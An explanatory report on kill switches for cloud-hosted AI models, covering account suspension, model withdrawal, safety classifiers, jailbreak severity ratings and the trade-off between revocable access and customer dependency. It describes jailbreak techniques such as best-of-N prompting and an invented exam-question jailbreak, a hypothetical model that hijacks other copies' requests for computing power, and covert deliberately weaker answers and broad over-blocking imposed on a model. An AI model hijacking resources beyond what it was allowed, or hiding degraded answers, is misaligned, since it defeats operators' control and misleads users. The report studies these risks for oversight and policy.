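# Kill switches for cloud-hosted AI models: the safety benefit of revocable access and the dependency risk it creates

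## What is a kill switch for a cloud-hosted model?

A kill switch for a cloud-hosted AI model is the ability to stop the model from serving some or all of its users, from one suspected criminal to every customer in the world. The model's provider, the company that runs it and sells or gives access to it, keeps the model on servers under its control and answers requests over the internet. Users never hold a copy, so they lose the model when the provider stops answering their requests.

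The same ability creates a safety benefit and a dependency risk. Revocable access, which a provider can end after granting it, lets the provider respond to dangers discovered only after release. The provider can cut off a user who is writing malware, or withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its testers thought. But hospitals, banks and software firms build services on the same models, and one decision, right or wrong, can stop all those services at once.

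### Weights, inference and the API

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, over many examples until the network gives useful answers. The file that stores the weights is, for most purposes, the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, so it matters a great deal who has it.

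Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an answer. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, the servers run the request through the model's weights to produce an itinerary. This takes specialised chips, and most organisations use somebody else's data centre for it.

People usually reach a hosted model through a chat window, while software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. Companies use APIs to build hosted models into their own products. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model without customers knowing which one.

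### One request, from a hospital and back

Suppose a hospital uses software that turns a doctor's notes into a discharge letter, and the software relies on Claude, the family of models made by the American company Anthropic. The hospital already rents computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, so it buys Claude there too, through Microsoft Foundry, with Microsoft as the reseller and Anthropic as the provider. The hospital uses its Azure account and pays through Azure, but Anthropic runs the model, as it explains in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

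When the doctor presses a button, the software puts the notes and an instruction into a request, adds the name of the model to use and a credential, and sends everything to the hospital's address on Azure. The credential is either a secret key or a temporary token that typically expires after an hour. If the credential is valid and the account is in good standing, the request goes on to the servers where Anthropic runs the model. These may be in Microsoft's data centres or be Anthropic's own, depending on the model and on an option the hospital chose during setup. The letter comes back by the same route, and the charge appears on the hospital's Azure bill.

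The request can fail at several points. Most of the errors below come from the troubleshooting advice in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

| Where the request stops | Usual reason | What the hospital's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Credential check | The key is wrong or the token has expired | Error 401, "unauthorized" |
| Permission check | The Azure account lacks the necessary rights | Error 403, "forbidden" |
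| Rate limit | Too many requests in a short time | Error 429, "too many requests" |
| Model lookup | The name is wrong, or the model is not available there | "Model not found" |
| Safety classifier | The request looks dangerous | A normal reply, marked as a refusal |

These are usually ordinary faults that a technician fixes, but they also show where someone could deliberately refuse service. Microsoft controls the account and Anthropic controls the running model, so either company can stop the discharge letters on its own.

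The safety classifier in the last row is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Each block applies to a single request and does not affect the account. The hospital's software receives a successful response with a note naming the policy area. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a different Claude model, called a fallback model, will usually answer the request that the first one declined. On Foundry, the hospital's software has to send the request to the fallback model itself, because Anthropic does not offer automatic fallback there.

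Classifiers do not catch everything, and some users get past a model's safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some forbidden information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic suspected that no provider can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, and it expected someone to find universal ones eventually. If that is right, blocking individual requests will never be enough, and a provider also needs a way to act against the person who sent the request or, in the worst case, against the model.

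Who controls the switch can depend on the reseller. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the maker's software into accounts run by Amazon staff, and the maker cannot enter those accounts or see customers' prompts. Amazon is then the provider in the sense used here, and a maker that wanted its model stopped on Bedrock would presumably have to get Amazon to stop it. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model, or to the whole service, if the customer breaks the terms or does not answer its questions.

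### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model's weights stay on servers the provider controls, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded and run by anyone. Bengio and colleagues set out seven degrees of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models released with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. The only step on that scale that really matters for a kill switch is the one at which the weights become available for download.

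Until a model is downloaded, its developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, investigate abuse, revoke access and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes tying a model's openness to its capabilities, lists these powers and argues that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safety mechanisms, build the model into an autonomous agent and pass the result on, all without the developer's help and possibly without its knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma".

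Sites where developers share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can achieve something like a partial recall by taking a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fix and hope that people install it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll one out to every user at once.

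This contrast between hosted and downloadable models is slightly overstated. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which makes an early version of it, says that developers of closed models can restrict or block access "in theory", a qualification that later versions tend to drop. In practice, developers first have to notice the misuse, identify who is responsible and be willing to lose a customer. They also have to keep the weights from being stolen, since they can't revoke access to a stolen copy any more than to a downloaded one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, but they thought security at some companies might not withstand a sophisticated attacker.

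The irreversibility of an open-weight release is attractive to the hospital. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider can take the model away, and patients' notes never leave the building. If it rents the model from a cloud company, that company can still cut it off, but the hospital can run the same weights with a competitor. If it loses access to a model whose weights the provider keeps private, it has to find a different model and check that the new one writes discharge letters as well as the old one did.

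### What people mean by "kill switch"

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the idea of a kill switch to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. It describes a range of possible switches for AI, from the chips up to the networks, each with an owner who has the technical means to use it. The owner need not be the company that developed the model. There is no agreement on how broad the term should be. NEPIC, an industry body in north-east England, applies it to any technical means of preventing access to a technology.

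In discussions of hosted models the phrase has several distinct uses.

*Account suspension* cuts off one user or customer while the model keeps running for the others. If the provider has found the right account, the suspension affects almost no one else.

*Model withdrawal* ends access for all users, temporarily or permanently. The provider doesn't need to know who is misusing the model, but legitimate users lose access too.

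By "kill switch", politicians often mean *a government's power to order either one*. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that one US bill would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage. A government can get much the same result without a law written for the purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every user.

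*Shutting down a data centre* means cutting the power or network connection to its machines. This is physically simple. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. But the same cable may also serve other models and other companies' work.

Security firms also use the term for a switch that the customer operates. CrowdStrike, for example, sells an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an organisation control its own access to AI models.

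This report covers account suspension, model withdrawal and the power of governments to order either. Powers over data centres and the pursuit of an AI system that has escaped its operator are related but separate subjects. Feldgoise and colleagues explain why misuse and escape need different tools. Someone misusing a commercial model has to go through its API, so a restriction there may be enough. An AI agent that has left its contained environment without its operator's knowledge could call for several broader measures at once, which several owners would have to coordinate. Vermeer thought that stopping such a system worldwide would be nearly impossible.

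Some researchers would rather drop the metaphor. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that it is reductive to boil such a complex web of technologies down to one switch, and Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions". This criticism seems right for plans to switch off "AI" in general. It has less force against a single hosted model, because the servers have a known owner who can stop serving everyone in an evening. Even then, more than one company may have to act, because some resellers have their own copies.

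### Cut-offs, outages and retirements

A hosted model can also become unavailable without anyone using a kill switch. An outage happens by accident, such as when a server fails, a network link goes down or an engineer installs a faulty update, and the provider wants to restore the service. Engineers can't shorten a deliberate cut-off, which lasts until somebody decides to end it. This difference matters to a hospital choosing a backup, because a second data centre running the same model may keep the service going during an outage but won't help if the provider has withdrawn the model everywhere.

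Retirement is the planned end of an old model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model no longer receives updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and recommended a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Customers using a publicly released model get at least 60 days' notice of its retirement, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software makers support their products.

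Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026. Make warned users of its automation software in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow built on the two models would fail after that date, and listed replacements. Anthropic received the export-control order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon that same month and removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day.

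Retirement and withdrawal are technically almost the same operation, since in both the provider stops serving a model to everyone. For a customer, the difference is that retirement comes with notice and a chance to test a successor before the old model goes, though notice helps only customers who act on it. Amazon sets its own end-of-life dates for the models on Bedrock, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that customers must change their own software in time, because they won't be moved to a newer model automatically. If a hospital overlooked the email, its discharge letters would stop, and its staff might not be able to tell at first whether the cause was a retirement, an outage or a cut-off.

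## How does a provider cut off access, step by step?

A provider that discovers misuse has many options short of withdrawing the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, defines its title term as any change a provider makes to a released model, or to access to it, to reduce a danger. The paper addresses cases that testing before release misses. The researchers expected such cases because users keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by connecting it to other software, and testers can't try a method that nobody has invented yet.

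### The measures, from narrowest to widest

| Measure | Whom it affects | How fast it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one request | The person who sent it | While the request is running | Nothing to undo, though a bad rule needs a retrained classifier |
| Send it to a fallback model | The same person, who gets a weaker answer | While the request is running | As above |
| Slow a user down | One user, or everyone under a general limit | As soon as the limit takes effect | Raise the limit |
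| Suspend a key or account | One customer and everyone who uses that customer's software | At once, after the provider has found the right account | Issue a new key or reopen the account |
| Disable a capability | Everyone who uses it, or only suspect accounts | At once for a tool, but often weeks if it takes retraining | Turn the tool back on, or retrain again |
| Bar a region or type of customer | Everyone in the group | Quickly, if the provider can tell who belongs to it | Lift the bar |
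| Withdraw the model | Every user | Within hours | Restart the service, often in stages |
| Delete the weights | Every user, for good | Quickly for one copy, more slowly for all of them | Train the model again, unless a copy survives |

A provider has to decide which requests to block. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It aims to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both criminals and professional security testers do, such as breaking into a network. It allows many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but blocks a large share of them to be safe. It aims to allow benign work, such as debugging, and considers most blocks of it false alarms.

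Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. The fallback means that users with innocent questions still get a reply, while limiting how much help a harmful request can get.

Slowing a user down limits the scale of misuse but does not end it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. AI agents work through long tasks by prompting the model repeatedly, so the higher limit makes them practical for the first time. Some people use them for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then spends several months tracking down the culprits before it raises the limit again.

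A provider can suspend only part of a customer's access. If it disables a single key, the program using that key stops, while the customer's other programs keep running on their own keys. Providers can also disable one tool. Before Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that spammers could use it, so the company added a way to disable the feature for suspicious accounts, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Removing an ability from the model itself is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual method, training on human ratings of the model's answers, steers a model away from dangerous answers but doesn't remove its ability to produce them.

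A provider can block a group of users only if it can identify them. It can usually guess a user's country from their internet address, although people can disguise it, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has blocked users in Italy. Nationality is harder to check. The US order of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider can also keep a list of customers who retain access when it cuts off everyone else.

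The technical part of a withdrawal can be very fast. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its own research work within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure doesn't cover the service customers use, but it suggests that deciding to withdraw a model takes longer than carrying out the decision.

Deleting the weights adds little protection against misuse by customers, who can't reach a withdrawn model, but it removes the risk that a thief takes the file or that the company later decides to restore the model. O'Brien and colleagues include deletion in their toolkit under "decommissioning", which can extend to destroying equipment.

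The full toolkit has twenty measures in five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often they can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what it may be used for, and shutdown. Providers can combine them. For example, an outside auditor might keep the right to retrain a model while ordinary customers lose it. Restrictions on what the model may be used for, such as a ban on using it in self-driving cars, are unusual because the provider has to know what its customers are doing, and it may not be able to see who their customers are or what they do.

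### From detection to restoration

Suppose a thief steals the key that the hospital's discharge-letter software uses and starts asking Claude for ransomware. Anthropic could notice in three ways. First, its classifiers, several of which can run at once, may flag individual requests. Second, its systems look for patterns, such as a sudden jump in an account's activity, and condense many conversations into summaries that can reveal a campaign no single conversation would show. Third, someone outside Anthropic may report the theft, such as the hospital or a researcher who has seen the stolen key on a hackers' forum.

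Outside reports are the least organised of the three. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and knows their staff personally. Even so, it finds that developers dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

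An alert then goes to triage, where someone works out whether it is real. The ransomware requests could be an attack, an approved exercise by the hospital's own security team, or ordinary questions that a classifier misread. O'Brien and colleagues warn that too many false alerts can lead staff to treat all alerts as noise. They suggest a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for drastic responses such as shutdown.

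The provider then decides whether to cut off access. Some of these decisions have to be automatic, because a pathogen design can't be taken back once a model has sent it out. Others need a person, because nobody can list every danger in advance. O'Brien and colleagues would settle beforehand who may decide what, and they leave open the possibility of sharing that power widely. On Toyota's production lines, for instance, any worker could pull a cord to stop the line. A provider may also have a reason to wait, as security teams sometimes do when they let an intruder carry on for a while to learn who the intruder is and what they want.

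In the hospital's case, enforcement might mean disabling the stolen key, which would stop the discharge letters along with the ransomware. This is containment, which stops the immediate harm. Remediation deals with the cause, in this case the leak that exposed the key. If the cause were a jailbreak, remediation would take longer because it would require a better classifier or a retrained model. The provider also has to tell its customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend first contacting those whose work affects people's safety, so that they can switch to a backup.

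The provider then checks that the fix works. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported jailbreak and found that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards. If the provider suspended an account, it instead checks whether the same person has come back under another name.

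The published descriptions neglect appeals. *Building safeguards for Claude* lists warnings and account terminations but gives no procedure for contesting them. The 2023 framework has no stage for appeals either, perhaps because it was written with catastrophes in mind, where one customer's complaint matters little. But an appeal would matter a great deal to the hospital, which would need to reach a person quickly, prove that a thief sent the requests and get a new key while its staff write letters by hand.

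Restoring one account can take minutes. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They want extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, and a review of why nobody foresaw the problem.

The framework divides the process into four stages, adapted from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. The first is preparation, in which the company works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting, assigns responsibilities and agrees on backups with its customers. Without preparation, the company has to improvise the other three stages during an emergency. Monitoring and analysis covers detection and triage, execution covers the decision and its enforcement, and recovery and follow-up covers the repair, the return to service and the lessons learned.

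### Why stored records matter

A classifier that looks at one request at a time can miss an attack spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question. Attackers can similarly break espionage and extortion campaigns into small tasks and spread them over several accounts.

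Anthropic had agreed not to keep some business customers' prompts or answers. From 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5, it required those customers to accept 30 days' storage to use that model or Mythos 5. By default, none of its staff could read the records. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged something, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each time they did so. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

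Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise between detecting attacks and protecting privacy. O'Brien and colleagues note that patient attackers can space out their actions until defenders no longer connect them. A slow enough campaign could presumably outlast a month of records. But a hospital or bank may have promised its patients or clients that no outside company will store their data.

Many regulated businesses found the rule difficult to accept, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software still searches them for signs of serious misuse but sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI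 had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

This works well for a stolen key because the hospital wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It would work less well if the customer were misusing the model, since the warning would go to the culprit. Anthropic still has its other powers. Eligible customers may use Fable 5 without stored records for a limited time while the new system is being introduced, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, classifiers and enforcement still apply to them, and the company can end the arrangement in response to misuse.

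### When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells the model

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company and the model's developer split the work. Anthropic might spot the ransomware requests, but Microsoft controls the hospital's account, so Microsoft would have to issue a new key. The two companies need to know how to reach each other, preferably before an incident.

The records are also divided among companies. The 30-day rule applied on every cloud, but records from Amazon's Bedrock service stayed with Amazon, and those from Google's cloud with Google. An attacker who spread a campaign across both clouds and an account bought directly from Anthropic would leave traces with three companies, and each might see too little to recognise the campaign.

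Access can also return at different times on different platforms. When the US government lifted its order on 30 June, Anthropic scheduled Fable 5's return to its own services for the next day, but promised only to restore access on the three big clouds "as quickly as possible". A customer who had bought the model through one of those clouds could therefore have waited longer than one who had bought it directly.

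O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer keep a record of every company that hosts its model, and require by contract that partners with a copy of the weights carry out its corrections. They also see an advantage in involving cloud companies, which own the data centres where most large-scale AI services run and know who rents how many chips. These companies could check the identity of anyone renting an unusually large number of chips, help the police trace an attack to a customer, and shut down a dangerous service. This would work even for an open-weight model on rented machines.

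### How bad is a jailbreak?

Triage is harder when the problem is a new jailbreak, because it may matter little or it may let any criminal who learns of it misuse the model. Until 2026 the industry had no agreed way to tell the two apart. That summer, after the June order, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informative, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

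The level depends on four criteria. To see how they might apply, suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attack code against online shops by making the request look like an exam question for security students. The researcher tells only the provider.

| Criterion | The invented jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No other public model writes this code, but half of it fails and only an expert can tell which half | Middling |
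| Breadth: how many different tasks does it work on? | Several kinds of flaw, but only in online shops | Middling |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort turns it into an attack? | One prompt, which usually works on the first or second try | High |
| Discoverability: how easily can attackers get hold of it? | A trusted researcher is keeping it secret | Zero |

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Its staff can raise that level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

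A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model stays the same. If someone posts the exam prompt on a public forum, discoverability goes from zero to the maximum. If another company then releases a free model that writes the same code for anyone who asks, capability gain drops to zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it at that time would have been serious, but today every security scanner detects it.

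Measuring a model's capability gain against existing tools seems right, since blocking one model achieves little if ten others give the same answer. But this baseline also suits Anthropic. When the company tested the finding that prompted the June order, several less capable models found the same software flaws, which suggests that its model added little or no capability. A government might reasonably choose a different baseline, particularly if it thinks the other models are also too dangerous.

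In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, proposed its own rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The Forum's criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's.

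### Emergency shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues think AI companies need an emergency stop like those in nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts. They say a company can stop a faulty model by taking it off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, decommissioning it, or barring its return until an independent reviewer approves. If earlier versions might share the fault, the company may have to withdraw those too.

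A company might shut off access for everyone if a partial restriction would leave attackers a way in. In one hypothetical case, a rival's model weights leak, and attackers use the model to devise prompts that defeat the company's filters faster than its engineers can fix them. The company considers keeping the service open to a list of trusted customers, but decides against it because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

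In another case, a user asks a model to develop a drug against all viruses, and the model starts hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power. So many customers complain about irrelevant answers that an automatic limit closes the service to all but essential users. By five in the morning the security team has realized there was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down rather than lose time waiting for permission. The team learns later that the model itself was responsible for the hack. Few companies would let a night-shift manager do this unless they had agreed to it well in advance.

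The authors acknowledge that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' products, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. They doubt that companies would act as quickly with a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products, and think regulation, industry standards or financial incentives might be needed.

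### What the laboratories have adopted

Much of the 2023 toolkit is now in use, though not all of that is due to the framework. It describes most of the tools as ones that would probably already be familiar to company staff, and OpenAI had blocked Italy before it was written. The clearest examples are at Anthropic, which filters answers, closes accounts, disables tools for suspect users, limits Mythos 5 to approved partners and routes blocked requests to a fallback model. Anthropic has also said it is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers blocking, monitoring and incident response.

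The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to set, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), partly because an ability that counts as advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Of these gaps, unclear authority matters most for a kill switch, because a company with excellent classifiers can still lose hours in an emergency while its managers work out who is allowed to withdraw the model.

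### The cost of partial blocks

Narrow measures spare most users from a withdrawal, but they also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to do this so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the June order flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

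The margin can be large in biology, where dangerous and useful work are often hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Students and patients who asked about a lab result could end up with a weaker model.

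On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. In the company's tests, it sent about 85% fewer biology-related questions from Fable 5 to the weaker fallback model, Opus 5, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, rerouting those extra questions had added no safety. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and ambiguous research requests, but it didn't publish a matching figure for the dangerous ones that get through. The company defends the broad early block by saying the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the change, so professional biologists and drug developers gained much less than patients did.

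Fable 5 also launched with a limit that, unlike these blocks, users could not see. It gave deliberately weaker answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page technical report and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the backlash, which began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the charge that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

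Hiding a block wastes the time of a determined attacker, who would rephrase the question and try again if the block were visible. But it also wastes honest users' time. They can't appeal against a block they don't know about, won't know to take the question to another model, and may build on a bad answer because they believe it was the best the model could do. Only a small share of traffic was affected, but nobody working in the field could tell whether their own requests were included. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible, while warning that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

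## Does revocable access reduce the harm from misuse?

Blocks, suspensions and withdrawals all have drawbacks for honest users, so it matters how much harm they prevent. Cutting off a user prevents a lot of harm if the provider notices the misuse early and the user can't find equally good help elsewhere. It prevents little if the damage is already done or the user regains access within days. The published cases include both outcomes but don't show which is more common.

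### The argument for keeping the weights

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that even strong checks before release may miss some risks, and that later changes can create new ones. If some dangers appear only after release, revocable access is valuable because it lets developers correct the model, and more valuable the worse they are at forecasting those dangers.

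Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this into a general approach to releasing AI. Under structured access, people can use a model but don't get enough information to make their own version. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building, and to laboratories that screen each order before printing DNA. The developer needs use controls, which decide who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Hosting the model makes both kinds of control much easier.

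The alternative in 2022 was to publish some parts of a model and withhold others. Shevlane argued that this works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no one can know enough to do good with it without also knowing enough to do harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some people couldn't use it at all, while others found substitute code online and had a working chatbot. Shevlane also thought it was a serious problem that developers can't reverse an open release, because a technology's effects depend on things that change later, such as what other tools exist and how many people want to misuse it.

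Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to the more powerful models they expected soon, arguing in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that open-sourcing had done more good than harm up to then, and thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, such as serious help with biological weapons.

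They argue that openness helps defenders less with powerful AI models than with ordinary software. Openness usually makes ordinary software safer because many people can find and fix its flaws. Finding safety flaws in a powerful AI model takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are rarely simple. Criminals can also train new abilities into a downloaded copy, and they have good reason not to install a fix that makes it less useful for crime.

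Structured access also gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane acknowledged that they might misuse it, especially when they have something to sell, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also doubted that open release would spread power evenly, since even if shops sold handcuffs to everyone, only the police would be allowed to make arrests with them. This second reply seems weaker than the first, because handcuffs are of little use without legal authority, while a hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it without anyone's permission.

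### What does the model add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues responded to the case against open release. They argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An open model that explains a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it just as well. They proposed that a full analysis identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then assess how much risk the model adds, how easily new defences could cope, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

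They then applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make images of a specific person and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. The researchers also warned against assuming that a closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail and its provider may not be able to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security tester doing the same thing.

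The two sides disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework covers known risks and does not account for "unknown unknowns". Shevlane's case for revocable access rests largely on dangers that nobody foresaw. If a regulator waits for evidence of marginal risk before restricting a model, evidence of an unforeseen danger will arrive after people have downloaded the weights. But anyone could use the possibility of unforeseen dangers to justify keeping any model closed forever, since no amount of safe experience rules them out.

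The 2024 judgement about software flaws is less convincing now. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group that set Claude to search network equipment for flaws continuously. The search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the equipment's makers) in a single month. The group used a hosted model, so the case shows how capable models have become but doesn't show how much risk open models add.

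The question Kapoor and colleagues asked remains more relevant today than their answer. In June 2026, Anthropic applied much the same test to a hosted model when it defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws.

### How much harm does a cut-off avert?

A simple formula helps to show when a cut-off is useful. Suppose that misuse does harm *h* a day and would last *L* days if nobody stopped it. The provider takes *D* days to detect it and cut off access. A share *q* of the harm that would have followed then returns by displacement, through another account, another provider or an open-weight model. If *D* is smaller than *L*, then:

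**Harm averted = (1 − q) · h · (L − D)**

The last bracket is the number of days the misuse would have continued without revocation. Multiplying it by *h* gives the harm over those days, and multiplying by 1 − *q* removes the share that returns even after access is revoked.

Suppose a gang uses a hosted model to run romance scams, robbing one victim a day (*h* = 1), and would carry on for 300 days. The provider notices after 20 days and closes the gang's accounts, but 60% of the harm expected over the remaining 280 days still occurs. The cut-off spares 0.4 × 1 × 280 = 112 of the 300 victims. The gang robs the other 188, 20 before the cut-off and 168 after it.

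| Change to the illustration | Victims spared, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| No change | 112 |
| The provider notices after 10 days | 116 |
| The provider notices after 200 days | 40 |
| 50% of the harm returns | 140 |
| 95% of the harm returns | 14 |

With these numbers, reducing displacement by one percentage point does as much good as detecting the gang a week earlier. The provider might therefore save more victims by warning other AI companies about the gang than by detecting it sooner.

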